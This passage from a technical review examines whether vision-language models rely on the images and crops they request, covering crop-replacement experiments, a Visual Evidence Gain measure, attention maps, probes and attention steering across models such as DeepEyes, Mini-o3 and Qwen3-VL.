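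In this example the model needs the photograph to answer "blue", yet the text gets the larger share because the photograph alone doesn't determine what to answer. A high text share therefore doesn't measure the language prior. If the model had given "blue" 90% from the question alone and the photograph had added nothing, the text share would have been 100%, but intermediate values are hard to interpret.

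For longer outputs, the researchers calculated the contributions to each output token, scaled them so that every token counted equally, and averaged them. They then summed the absolute values separately for text and image. The table gives the image shares for 100 questions from a standard VQA dataset.

| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
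| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% | 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% | 17% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% | 17% |

Text dominated every answer, with shares of 85% to 97%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. The split between text and image also treats the image as a whole. Most images had only 36 patches, and a distant mug would fill a small part of one patch.

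The image contributed more to explanations than to answers in all four models, though only slightly more in mPLUG-Owl3, the newest. Explanations are longer than answers, but Parcalabescu and Frank rule that out as the reason because their method balances the number of text and image parts. They don't settle on a cause. One likely reason is that an explanation has to describe things. A model can give a one-word answer to "What colour is the banana?" from the question alone, but it needs details from the picture to write a sentence about a banana on a blue plate beside a window.

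A detailed explanation is weak evidence about how a model reached its answer, because the model can use the image for the explanation even when the image contributed little to the answer. The researchers also compared how much each word and image patch contributed to the answer and to the explanation that followed, on a scale where 1 means identical contributions and 0 means unrelated ones. Scores ranged from −0.07 for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral to 0.43 for mPLUG-Owl3.

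### Hiding the evidence and hiding the model's box

Annotators or detectors chose the regions in all the regional tests above. If a model boxes the red mug but answers "blue" from the full photograph, blurring the far mug could change its answer without showing that the box is misleading. To detect this, the experimenter would have to blur the model's own box, which would probably leave the answer "blue" unchanged.

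Blurring the far mug in the full photograph also removes it from any crop that a crop-and-zoom model later takes. If the answer then changes, we can't tell whether the model had used the full photograph or the crop. Telling them apart requires changing only the crop.

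## Replacing the region the model asked for

An experimenter can change only the crop by letting the model request a region, such as the far desk in the office photograph, and then returning a different one, such as a patch of carpet.

Two studies ran this test on some of the same models, and their main results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that wrong crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes or Pixel Reasoner. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues found much the same for those two models on most benchmarks, but the accuracy of three other models collapsed when given replacement crops.

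### Wrong crops and wrong text

Liu and colleagues changed either the crops or the text in a model's reasoning, kept the other fixed, and compared the final answers. To spoil a crop, they randomly shifted and resized the model's box until it barely overlapped the original (an IoU below 0.1, for example), and used that region instead. To spoil the text, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake that matched one of the question's wrong options, such as changing "the green cart" to "the black cart" everywhere it appeared. They used only runs in which the model had requested a crop. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

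| Benchmark | Change | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | Wrong crop | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| V\* | Wrong text | −13.1 | −8.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Wrong crop | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Wrong text | −13.3 | −4.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Wrong crop | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Wrong text | −9.0 | −3.2 |

The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether these differences were larger than chance would explain. The test uses only the questions whose answers changed, comparing how many went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. All six text effects in the table were statistically significant, and none of the crop effects was.

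A test on fewer than 200 questions could miss a modest effect, so the number of changed answers is more informative than the non-significant result. The published p-values imply that, on V\*, wrong crops turned four of DeepEyes's right answers wrong and two of its wrong answers right, out of 191 questions. For Pixel Reasoner, the implied numbers are four and one, out of 183. Very few right answers on V\* therefore needed the right crop. These counts miss changes from one wrong answer to another.

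Other ways of spoiling the crop gave similar results. Replacing it with random noise lowered V\* accuracy by 0.5 points for DeepEyes and raised it by 0.5 for Pixel Reasoner. In another test, the researchers masked the annotated target inside the crop, or a random patch if the crop had missed the target. This lowered accuracy by 0.5 points for DeepEyes and 1.1 for Pixel Reasoner. The only significant result was a two-point drop for Pixel Reasoner with noise, on single-object questions in HR-Bench 8K. One significant result among the 18 comparisons with noise is not surprising.

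The test can detect dependence on the crop when it exists. Liu and colleagues trained a third model with a reward for crops that are sufficient to answer the question. With wrong crops, it lost 7 of its 174 right answers on V\* and gained none, a significant drop of 3.7 points. Even so, it kept the other 167. It also lost 17.8 points when the text contained mistakes, more than the other two models did, so it had not simply switched from relying on text to relying on crops.

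The much larger effect of text is less telling than it looks, because GPT-4o's mistake states a particular wrong answer, while a random patch of the photograph usually supports no answer. A closer match would be a crop that supports a wrong option, such as one showing a green mug when the right answer is "blue". The experiment shows that these models tend to follow a false statement in their own reasoning, but it doesn't show that an equally misleading crop would not affect their answers.

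Keeping the text fixed also limits what the test can detect, because that text may already contain the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepEyes states or implies an answer before its first crop on 88% of V\* questions. If a run has several crops, the text between them can also describe what the earlier ones showed, so the model may repeat an answer it originally took from a crop that the experimenter has since replaced.

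### Replacing every crop during the run

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by running each model from the start and replacing every crop, as the model requested it, with one of the same shape from a random part of the photograph. The model could respond to the replacement, including by requesting another crop, up to a limit of 12 requests. They counted a run as wrong if it reached the limit without an answer.

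They also ran each model without the crop tool, prompting it to reason step by step. The table gives the results on V\*.

| Model | Accuracy, no crop tool | Accuracy, real crops | Accuracy, random crops | Requests per question, real crops | Requests per question, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
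| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 |

The result for DeepEyes is the easiest to interpret. The model crops about once per question, and replacing its crops with random ones changed its accuracy by no more than 1.6 points on any of five benchmarks. The experiment did not keep the text that followed the original crop fixed, so that text can't explain why accuracy changed so little.

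Thyme's accuracy was just as stable, but this is little evidence of how it uses crops. It made about one crop request for every ten V\* questions, so most of its runs had no crop to replace.

Thyme shows that a benefit from the crop tool need not come from the crops themselves. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a benchmark of high-resolution photographs of real scenes, the model scored 48.9% without the tool, 55.2% with it, and 56.2% when the tool returned random crops in place of the regions it had asked for. The gain may have come from the prompt, since the run without the tool used a different one.

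Pixel Reasoner's dependence on its crops varied by benchmark. Replacing them with random crops lowered its accuracy by 2.1 to 3.6 points on four benchmarks, but by 15.1 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, from 64.4% to 49.3%. Testing on V\* alone would have missed this larger drop. The crop tool had also helped most on MME-RealWorld-Lite, raising accuracy by 10 points.

### Why accuracy collapsed

The collapse of the other three models is weaker evidence that they rely on their crops than it appears. Mini-o3 answered 82.3% of V\* questions correctly without the crop tool. If random crops only withheld the evidence in the real ones, its accuracy should have fallen to about that level, a loss of 5.5 points. It fell by 64.2 points, so most of the loss must have come from something else.

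The number of requests suggests that Mini-o3 often treated an irrelevant crop as a miss and requested another, which was also random. It reached the request limit in 84.8% of runs, compared with 59.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 50.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B. In ordinary use, a second request might have found the target, but in this experiment it could do so only by luck.

To measure the effect of running out of requests, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and required an answer from any model that reached the limit. With random crops, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 30.4% to 73.0% and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 38.2% to 69.6%. Missing answers therefore explain roughly two thirds of the fall in accuracy for both models. Mini-o3's accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 36.6%, recovering about a fifth of its fall.

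These proportions are approximate because results vary between runs. In two further runs with random crops and no forced answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 36.1% and 28.8%, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 46.1% and 42.9%. Mini-o3's scores stayed within about a point of its score in the first run.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining fall reflects a real loss of visual evidence, although they allow that other reactions may contribute. The scores without the tool suggest that they contribute a great deal. Even with forced answers, Qwen3-VL-8B was 11 points less accurate than without any crops, and Mini-o3 was 46 points less accurate. Missing evidence alone should not make a model worse than it is without the tool. After many failed attempts, a model may be responding to a long series of irrelevant images and to its own statements that it can't find the object.

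Another comparison supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues returned black images instead of random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% rather than 30.4%. A black image contains no evidence, so it can't have been more useful as evidence than a random crop. The model averaged 4.5 requests instead of 6.5 and reached the limit less than half as often. When asked about the material of a glove, for example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered "rubber" from the original photograph.

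Models can also respond differently to different kinds of replacement. Mini-o3 did worse with black images (13.6%) than with random crops (23.6%). The size of the drop therefore depends on how a model reacts to the particular replacement as well as how much it relies on the missing crop.

This helps explain why the two groups of models differ so much. DeepEyes, Thyme and Pixel Reasoner made no more requests when their crops were wrong, so they never entered a long search. Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models kept requesting crops. DeepEyes and Mini-o3 share a base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the base model alone can't explain the difference. Their later training is a likely cause, but their settings may also contribute. Wang and colleagues used each model's recommended settings, which made DeepEyes's output deterministic and Mini-o3's random.

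### Random features in VGR

VGR inserts stored features from the chosen region into the decoder's text instead of returning a crop. In one test, Wang and colleagues, who developed VGR, kept the correct box coordinates in the text but inserted features from a random box. In a second test, they replaced both the coordinates and the features. They report that accuracy fell substantially in both tests, and more in the second.

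Their published figures don't support this conclusion. With its real features, VGR scores 67.7% on V\* and 43.6% on MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about images. The table for the random features gives 37.4% or 37.7% on V\*, which would be a large fall, but about 72.7% on MMStar, which would be a very large improvement. All 12 numbers in that table also appear, in the same order, in the team's comparison of two sets of training data, where ten of them are listed under different benchmark names. This looks like a copying error, so the only remaining support for the conclusion is the written statement that accuracy fell.

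Even if random features did lower VGR's accuracy a lot, much of the drop could come from the wrong features misleading the model, since a version with no inserted features did almost as well as the version with them. In a configuration with fewer image tokens, the version without them scored 66.2% on the chart benchmark ChartQA, and the version with them scored 67.7%. The difference was 0.5 points on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about documents.

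### Measuring one crop at a time

When every crop is replaced, the effect of the missing evidence is mixed with the effects of everything the model does afterwards. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues also measured the immediate effect of a single crop, using a quantity they call Visual Evidence Gain (VEG).

The calculation uses the probabilities that the model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. The researchers stop the run, add the marker that normally introduces the final answer, and read the probability of each option's letter. They then calculate the gap g:

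g = P(right option) − P(most likely wrong option)

The gap is 1 if the model is certain of the right answer and −1 if it is certain of a wrong one. The researchers measure it at three points:

- g_before, before the model requests the crop
- g_real, after the request and the real crop
- g_random, after the same request and a random crop of the same shape

The real crop changes the gap by g_real − g_before, and the random crop changes it by g_random − g_before. VEG is the difference between these two changes:

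VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

Suppose the office question has the options "blue", "red", "green" and "white". Before the crop, the model gives "blue" 55% and "red" 25%, a gap of 0.30. With the real crop of the far desk, "blue" rises to 88% and "red" falls to 8%, a gap of 0.80. With a random crop, "blue" gets 82% and "red" 12%, a gap of 0.70. The real crop raises the gap by 0.50 and the random crop raises it by 0.40, so VEG is only 0.10.

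The random crop controls for the effect of the request itself, because the text before both crops is identical. It also controls for the effects of the measurement. Asking for an answer just as the model is about to request a crop interrupts its usual sequence, which alone might make its preferences less clear before the crop than after it.

Wang and colleagues measured VEG on V\* for three models, averaging over three random crops for each real one.

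| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change with the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Average change with a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Average VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Crops with almost no effect (VEG within 0.01 of zero) | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Crops with a substantial effect (VEG beyond 0.1 either way) | 13% | 34% | 29% |
| Crops requested when the gap was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |

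Cropping greatly increased DeepEyes's confidence in the right answer, but random crops produced 87% of the same increase. Without this comparison, its crops would have seemed the most useful of the three models' crops, when they were the least useful.

Wang and colleagues call DeepEyes "structurally inactive", which is a little too strong. Its average VEG is close to Mini-o3's, and 13% of its crops had a substantial effect. Mini-o3's average is low partly because it requests more crops and the later ones help less. Its average VEG fell from 0.104 for the first crop to 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 after that. For first crops alone, the averages were 0.054 for DeepEyes, 0.104 for Mini-o3 and 0.196 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

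Qwen3-VL-8B used its crops mainly when it was unsure. Average VEG was about 0.55 when the gap before the crop was 0.95 or less, and about zero when it was higher. Wang and colleagues say the second average is near zero because a nearly certain model has little room to improve. But VEG could still be large in these cases if a misleading random crop reduced the gap. The result therefore also suggests that random crops rarely lowered the model's confidence much when it was right.

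VEG measures whether a crop helps the model reach the right answer, not whether the answer depends on the crop. If a crop of the red mug changes the answer from "blue", which is correct, to "red", the answer depends on the crop but VEG is negative. This happened often enough to make Qwen3-VL-8B's average VEG negative (−0.20) in runs that ended in a wrong answer, compared with +0.28 in runs that ended in a right one. Because positive and negative values partly cancel in the overall average, the share of crops with a substantial effect is a better guide to dependence.

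The measure also captures only the model's immediate preference. After a random crop, Mini-o3 would often crop again instead of answering, and the calculation doesn't include those later crops. This helps isolate the effect of the crop's content, but it can't predict the final answer of a model that would have kept searching.

For questions without listed options, Wang and colleagues replaced the gap with the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer. On VisualProbe, Qwen3-VL-8B's median score was slightly positive when it answered correctly (0.017) and clearly negative when it answered incorrectly (−0.416). DeepEyes's medians were close to zero in both cases. The scores varied widely, so the researchers treat these results only as support for the multiple-choice findings.

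### Four kinds of run

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort each run into one of four groups:

- **No call:** the model requests no crop.
- **Calling without looking:** the gap is already above 0.95 before the first crop, or no crop has a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** at least one crop helps, but the model continues to request crops after the gap has passed 0.95, or it reaches the limit.
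- **Calibrated:** at least one crop helps, and the model stops in time.

The last two columns of the table show the accuracy gained from the crop tool on V\* and how much of that gain came from calibrated runs, both in percentage points.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain | Gain from calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | 0.5 |
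| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | 5.5 | 3.3 |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of runs classed as "calling without looking", but for different reasons. The published counts imply that 125 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 135 runs in this group were classed this way because the model already strongly favoured the right answer. That was true of only 56 of DeepEyes' 139 runs. In the other 83, DeepEyes had favoured the right answer less strongly, but its crop did not help.

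Requesting a crop when the model already favours the right answer mostly wastes computation. It is a more serious problem if a crop doesn't help when the model is uncertain, because the extra detail should be most useful then. Grouping the two cases together makes Qwen3-VL-8B look more like DeepEyes than it is.

The group name "calling without looking" can also be misleading. A run whose only crop pushes the model towards a wrong answer has a negative VEG, so it is counted in this group even though the crop affected the answer. Such cases were uncommon. VEG was below −0.05 for 5.2% of DeepEyes's first crops and 8.3% of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

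The text that the models generated before cropping gives the grouping some independent support. It already gave the final answer in about 58% of runs labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

Accuracy gains are concentrated in calibrated runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A run counts as calibrated only if it contains a crop that moves the model towards the right answer, so these runs should show the largest gains anyway. For DeepEyes, the group's whole contribution is one extra right answer among 15 runs. For most of the models, few runs are calibrated, which is the more useful finding.

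The share of calibrated runs also depends on the threshold for near-certainty, at least for Mini-o3. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 increased Mini-o3's share from 33.0% to 52.4%, while DeepEyes's share stayed between 7.3% and 8.9%. On HR-Bench 4K, 42.8% of Mini-o3's runs were calibrated, compared with 10.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 4.9% for DeepEyes.

### When the answer does not change

If replacing the crop doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the crop. The full photograph may also have been enough to answer the question without it. Or the model may have detected that the crop was wrong and found the answer elsewhere.

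The gap before the crop helps separate the first two explanations. DeepEyes requested 98 first crops when its gap was 0.95 or less, so there was still room for the crop to help. For 72 of them, the real crop had almost the same effect as a random one. The same was true for 22 of 132 crops for Mini-o3 and 6 of 56 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Cropping when it could already answer the question therefore does not fully explain DeepEyes's stable accuracy.

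But this doesn't prove that DeepEyes ignored all 72 crops. A real crop that misses the target may be no more useful than a random one, and human annotators found DeepEyes's crops sufficient on only 56.5% of V\* questions. A stricter test would replace only crops that people judged sufficient, on questions the model could not answer from the full photograph. If the answers still did not change, the model would be failing to use evidence it needed.

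A model's response can show whether it detected a wrong crop. In the glove question, DeepEyes received random noise and Qwen3-VL-8B received a black image, and both answered "rubber". Although both answers count as unaffected by the crop, Qwen3-VL-8B's response mentioned a problem with the image, while DeepEyes's described a smooth blue glove as if the crop had shown one.

A model can also recover by cropping again, as FaithTwI did after most misses in the study by Zhao and colleagues. If the experimenter replaces only the first crop, the model may take its answer from the second, and the result would wrongly suggest that it doesn't rely on crops. Replacing every crop prevents this but causes the endless searches that made Mini-o3's accuracy collapse.

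A comparison of regions and answers on another benchmark broadly agrees with these results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about high-resolution images, in which the evidence covered less than 1% of the image on average. On the 100 questions that only required recognising a detail, DeepEyes, the model least affected by random crops, gave a right answer after cropping the wrong region 38% of the time, compared with 8% for Mini-o3 and 9% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

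Thyme's figure was 44%, but it cropped on only 16 of these questions. The percentages fit a calculation based on those 16 alone, which would make 44% seven answers. The scoring also favours models that make large crops. Li and colleagues accept a crop if it covers more than half of the evidence or if the evidence fills more than half of the crop, so a crop of the whole image would pass. Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models tend to make large crops, while DeepEyes crops tightly.

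### Closed models

These results come from open models, and it is uncertain whether they apply to the closed models that most people use. Li and colleagues report only the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, because the crops that closed models make internally are hard to obtain. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues leave the question open for o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders replace the images that these models receive while reasoning. OpenAI also doesn't provide the token probabilities needed to calculate VEG.

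An experimenter can still run part of the test on a closed model if the model can use a crop tool that the experimenter supplies. The experimenter then controls which image the tool returns, and can compare final answers without access to the model's probabilities. This would show how the model responds to the supplied tool, but the model might behave differently with its built-in one. The company that runs the model is in the best position to replace the crops from the built-in tool.

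## Attention and internal signals

Researchers can also inspect what an open model computes between receiving a question and writing an answer. If they could tell from these internal values where an answer came from, they would not need to swap crops or blur photographs. Most work of this kind examines attention weights, but some researchers instead train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal vectors.

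### What attention weights and probes measure

A decoder is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer, every token gathers information from the tokens before it, including those that represent patches of the image. It gives each earlier token i a weight a_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the layer computes

gathered information = Σ a_i × v_i

where v_i is a vector that the layer derives from token i. Each layer runs several sets of weights side by side, called heads. An attention map shows the weights on the image patches, usually averaged over heads.

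If a layer gives the patches on the far mug a large attention weight just before the model writes "blue", much of what that layer gathers comes from those patches. But their vectors may describe the mug's shape rather than its colour, or later layers may not use them. The model might also have written "blue" wherever the attention fell, because its language prior already favoured that answer.

To build a probe, a researcher collects internal vectors for many images and labels each image with some property, such as whether the mug is blue. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier works on new images, the vectors contain that information in a form that is easy to extract, though the decoder may not extract it. Zhang similarly distinguishes probes and attention maps, which test what information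 is present inside a model, from changes to the image, which test what information the output uses.

### Attention to the evidence when the answer is wrong

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, asked whether models answer wrongly because they miss the evidence. They used the VisualCoT dataset, where people have boxed the evidence for each question. In each layer, they compared the average attention on patches inside and outside the boxes. Early layers attended mostly to the question's text. In later layers, evidence patches got much more attention than other patches, even on questions the model answered wrongly. In one example, the later layers attended to the right region, but the model's answer wrongly linked "logitech" to "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in training text.

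The researchers measured how well attention picks out the evidence using AUC, the probability that a random evidence patch gets more attention than a random patch from elsewhere in the image. Chance is 50%. They then made the evidence more prominent by darkening the image where attention was low, using a smoothed attention map from the 10% of layers that located evidence best. Brightness ranged from half the original in patches with no attention to the full original in patches with the most.

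The table gives averages over four datasets of questions about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

| Model | AUC, first half of layers | AUC, second half of layers | Accuracy, original image | Accuracy, highlighted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% | 79.5% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.3% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 75.8% |
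| Gemma-3-4B | 56.5% | 65.9% | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55.4% | 68.1% | 69.3% | 75.3% |

Highlighting raised accuracy by an average of 5.67 points across all eight models tested. The four models in the table used their own attention maps and gained 5.5 points on average. Extracting attention from the other four, which were from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families, used too much memory, so Liu and colleagues highlighted their images with maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore doesn't show that this model had located the evidence itself.

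Darkening the background adds no detail to the evidence, so the gain suggests that some errors had a cause other than illegible text. But the prompt also changed, with a new instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could help on questions that require exact wording. A control prompt with an instruction to focus on the relevant evidence changed accuracy by less than one point, but it didn't restrict answers to words in the picture. Running the new prompt on the original images would show how much of the gain came from the highlighting.

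### The same gap on pages of text

In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they turned passages of text into page images for models to read. The software that draws a page records the position of every word, so they knew exactly which patches held the evidence. They measured attention from the last token before the answer in four models: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph, a further-trained version of the GLM model.

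In roughly the first half of the layers, evidence patches got no more attention than the rest of the page. From the middle layers on, attention to them rose sharply and stayed high through the last layer. The curves for right and wrong answers had the same shape. Attention to the evidence was slightly lower for wrong answers, mostly in the two GLM models, but still well above attention to the rest of the page. Zeng and colleagues call this pattern "localisation without utilisation".

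They then redrew the pages with the evidence in letters 1.5 times as large and again asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different passages.

| | Right with enlarged evidence | Wrong with enlarged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the plain page | 260 | 55 |
| Wrong on the plain page | 219 | 466 |

Enlarging the evidence raised accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%. It corrected 32% of the 685 answers the model had got wrong on the plain page and made 17% of its right answers wrong. Zeng and colleagues write that it fixed 21.9% of the wrong answers, but that figure is a share of all 1,000 questions.

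The other 466 errors remained even though the evidence was larger and stood out from the rest of the page. Some may be failures to combine the facts. The 219 corrections are also hard to interpret, because large letters are both easier to read and more noticeable. If the model had attended to the right words but misread them, enlarging them would help by making them easier to read, and the original problem would have been perception. Enlarging the whole page by the same factor would help separate the two effects.

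Neither study shows that the models read the evidence correctly before answering wrongly. Attention to a patch shows where a layer gathered information, but that information could be a blurry or mistaken version of the word. A direct check would be to ask the model to copy out the words it attended to. If it copied them correctly but still answered wrongly, the fault would lie in how it used them.

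### When the written box and the attention disagree

In a crop-and-zoom model, researchers can compare attention with the box that the model writes. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ConFoThinking*, did this on V\* for Pixel Reasoner and for Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool. They kept the cases in which the written box had an IoU below 0.1 with the true region and the final answer was wrong. For each layer they calculated a score for a region R:

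s(R) = average attention on patches in R ÷ average attention on all patches of the image

A score of 3 means patches in the region got three times the average attention. If the box matched where the model's attention was concentrated, the box should score higher than the true region.

In the middle layers of both models, the true region scored higher than the predicted box. In the late layers, attention shifted towards the predicted box, which could then score higher than the true region. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models located the right region but went wrong when converting its location into coordinates. They point out that a small error in a written coordinate can move the box a long way.

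The box a model writes can therefore differ from the region it attended to. In the office photograph, a model might write a box around the red mug although its middle layers attended mostly to the blue one farther away. If it then correctly answered "blue", a user would suspect a lucky guess, but the model might have taken the colour from the blue mug in the full photograph. This would help explain why right answers so often come with poor boxes. But Wu and colleagues examined only wrong answers, so they did not test this explanation.

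The sample was also small. The two models' accuracy on V\* implies about 30 wrong answers for Pixel Reasoner and about 25 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and not all of those had a bad box. Some of the bad boxes may also have contained the target, because a loose box around a tiny target has a very low IoU. In those cases, higher attention on the target than on the average patch in the box would suggest that the model had looked in the right part of its box.

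The late drift may have produced the wrong coordinates, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or it may have occurred because the model had already selected the wrong object. They averaged attention over the question and the generated text, and a model tends to attend to an object while generating text about it.

A map of where a model looked can also depend on which layer and which words the researcher chooses. On VisualCoT, the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B with the strongest attention to the true region varied by question. Layer 22 was the most common, but it came first on only 19.3% of questions. On V\*, attention from a short description of what to look for, written by GPT-5, was more concentrated on the target than attention from the question.

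Attention still contains location information that a system can use. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to describe what to look for, and trained a separate detector to turn the resulting attention map into a box. Accuracy on V\* was 88.0% using crops from these boxes, 86.4% using written coordinates, and 84.3% without a crop. The gain over written coordinates was only about three questions. Accuracy reached 92.1% when they also trained the model to concentrate its attention on the target in one layer, so the largest improvement came from changing the attention.

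### Attention on the first crop

How much attention a crop gets is a more relevant measure for a model that has already received one. Zhao and colleagues measured this on V\* as each model generated its response to the first crop. For each new token, they calculated the shares of attention that went to the full image, the crop, and several stretches of text, then averaged these shares over all layers, heads, tokens and questions.

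The table shows these shares alongside the results of the same team's audit of claims about crops. The last column gives how much more often the model reported seeing the target in a crop that showed it than in a random crop.

| Model | Attention on the first crop | Extra reports when the target was present |
|---|---|---|
| FaithTwI | 7.7% | 89 points |
| Pixel Reasoner | 6.0% | 41 points |
| CodeV | 1.1% | 11 points |
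| DeepEyes | 0.7% | about 0 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. DeepEyes is the clearest match, since its crops got almost no attention and replacing them had hardly changed its accuracy. FaithTwI gave less attention to the question and its own first turn than the other three models did (11.6%, compared with 18.3% to 25.8%), which fits its greater reliance on the crop.

The share of attention a model gives its crops matches its behaviour less well. Pixel Reasoner gave its crops almost as much attention as FaithTwI did, yet it was far more likely to report seeing the target in a blank image. CodeV and DeepEyes had similarly low shares but made opposite errors, so the share can't predict whether a model will wrongly accept a crop or wrongly reject it.

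A crop can also get a low share of attention because it is small. If every image token gets the same attention, a crop of 1,000 tokens will get ten times the share of a crop of 100. DeepEyes makes very tight crops, so part of the difference may come from the number of tokens. Wu and colleagues' region scores avoid this problem because they average over patches. The matching order is encouraging, but four models are too few to show whether attention made the difference.

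### What it means to detect a blur

Zhang used probes to test whether the vision encoder, which precedes the decoder, registers a change in the image that the decoder's answer does not reflect. Zhang reused the 83 questions that the Visual Sensitivity Index had marked as insensitive to the regional blur for Qwen3-VL-8B. For each of six models, Zhang trained a probe to tell blurred images from clean ones using the final-layer vectors of that model's encoder.

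The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The model's top answer token changed on only two to nine of the same 83 questions (2% to 11%). Zhang interprets this as a failure to pass information from the encoder to the output.

But detecting blur doesn't show that the encoder had represented the content of the answer. Blurring softens edges and removes fine texture, and a probe can detect those changes without any information about what the object is. If the far mug is too small for the encoder to represent its colour, blurring it might still change the encoder's vectors enough for a probe to detect, even though the decoder would have no colour information to use.

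The unchanged answers are ambiguous too. A blurred blue mug is still blue, so a model that reads its colour from the image should give the same answer before and after the blurring. Zhang's detector also probably blurred something irrelevant on some questions, so those answers should not have changed either.

Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest rate of changed answers, but Zhang included only questions for which its output was nearly unchanged. The results for the other five models, whose answers changed on 6% to 11% of questions, are more informative because Zhang did not select the questions by their outputs.

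Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This exaggerates the disconnect, because random guessing would also give a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5. On a comparison set of questions where the blur had changed the output more, the probes were 86% to 91% accurate and the top token changed more often. One explanation is that the blur made less difference to the 83 images.

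A better probe would predict the answer itself, such as the colour of the mug, from the encoder's vectors. If it succeeded on questions the model answered wrongly, the information would have been available and the decoder would have failed to use it. Researchers can also test whether the decoder uses particular vectors by copying them from a run on one image into a run on another and checking whether the answer changes. Zhang proposes this method, called activation patching, as a next step.

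### Steering attention towards a region

Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, changed the attention weights and measured the effect on answers. They started from the observation that some image patches, called attention sinks, attract heavy attention regardless of the question. In a photograph of a café, the early and final layers attended to nearly the same patches whether the prompt asked for the price of an espresso, the time, or a description of the scene. Only the middle layers shifted their attention, to the menu board for the price and to the clock for the time.

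These studies report conflicting results for the final layers. Zeng and colleagues found that attention to the evidence stayed high through the last layer, while Wu and colleagues found that attention drifted towards the written box. The studies differ in their models, images and choice of words, so an attention map from the last layer alone is a poor basis for any general claim.

SAGE uses an outside vision model to choose a set of image patches. At one layer, it adds 5 to the attention scores of the chosen patches and subtracts 2 from those of all other patches, before the layer converts the scores into weights. This multiplies the weight of a chosen patch relative to an unchosen patch by e⁷, or roughly 1,100. The image, the question and the model's learned parameters stay the same.

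Song and Yoo's main results use the layer that worked best on each benchmark, which favours their method. They also ran a fairer test on an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with one layer fixed in advance. They chose layer 24 because its attention depended least on sinks. As a control, they steered attention equally strongly towards the same number of random patches.

| Benchmark | No steering | Chosen patches | Random patches |
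|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 44.0% | 54.6% | 43.1% |
| GQA | 57.1% | 62.3% | 57.0% |
| POPE | 72.7% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| ScienceQA | 68.1% | 68.6% | 68.0% |

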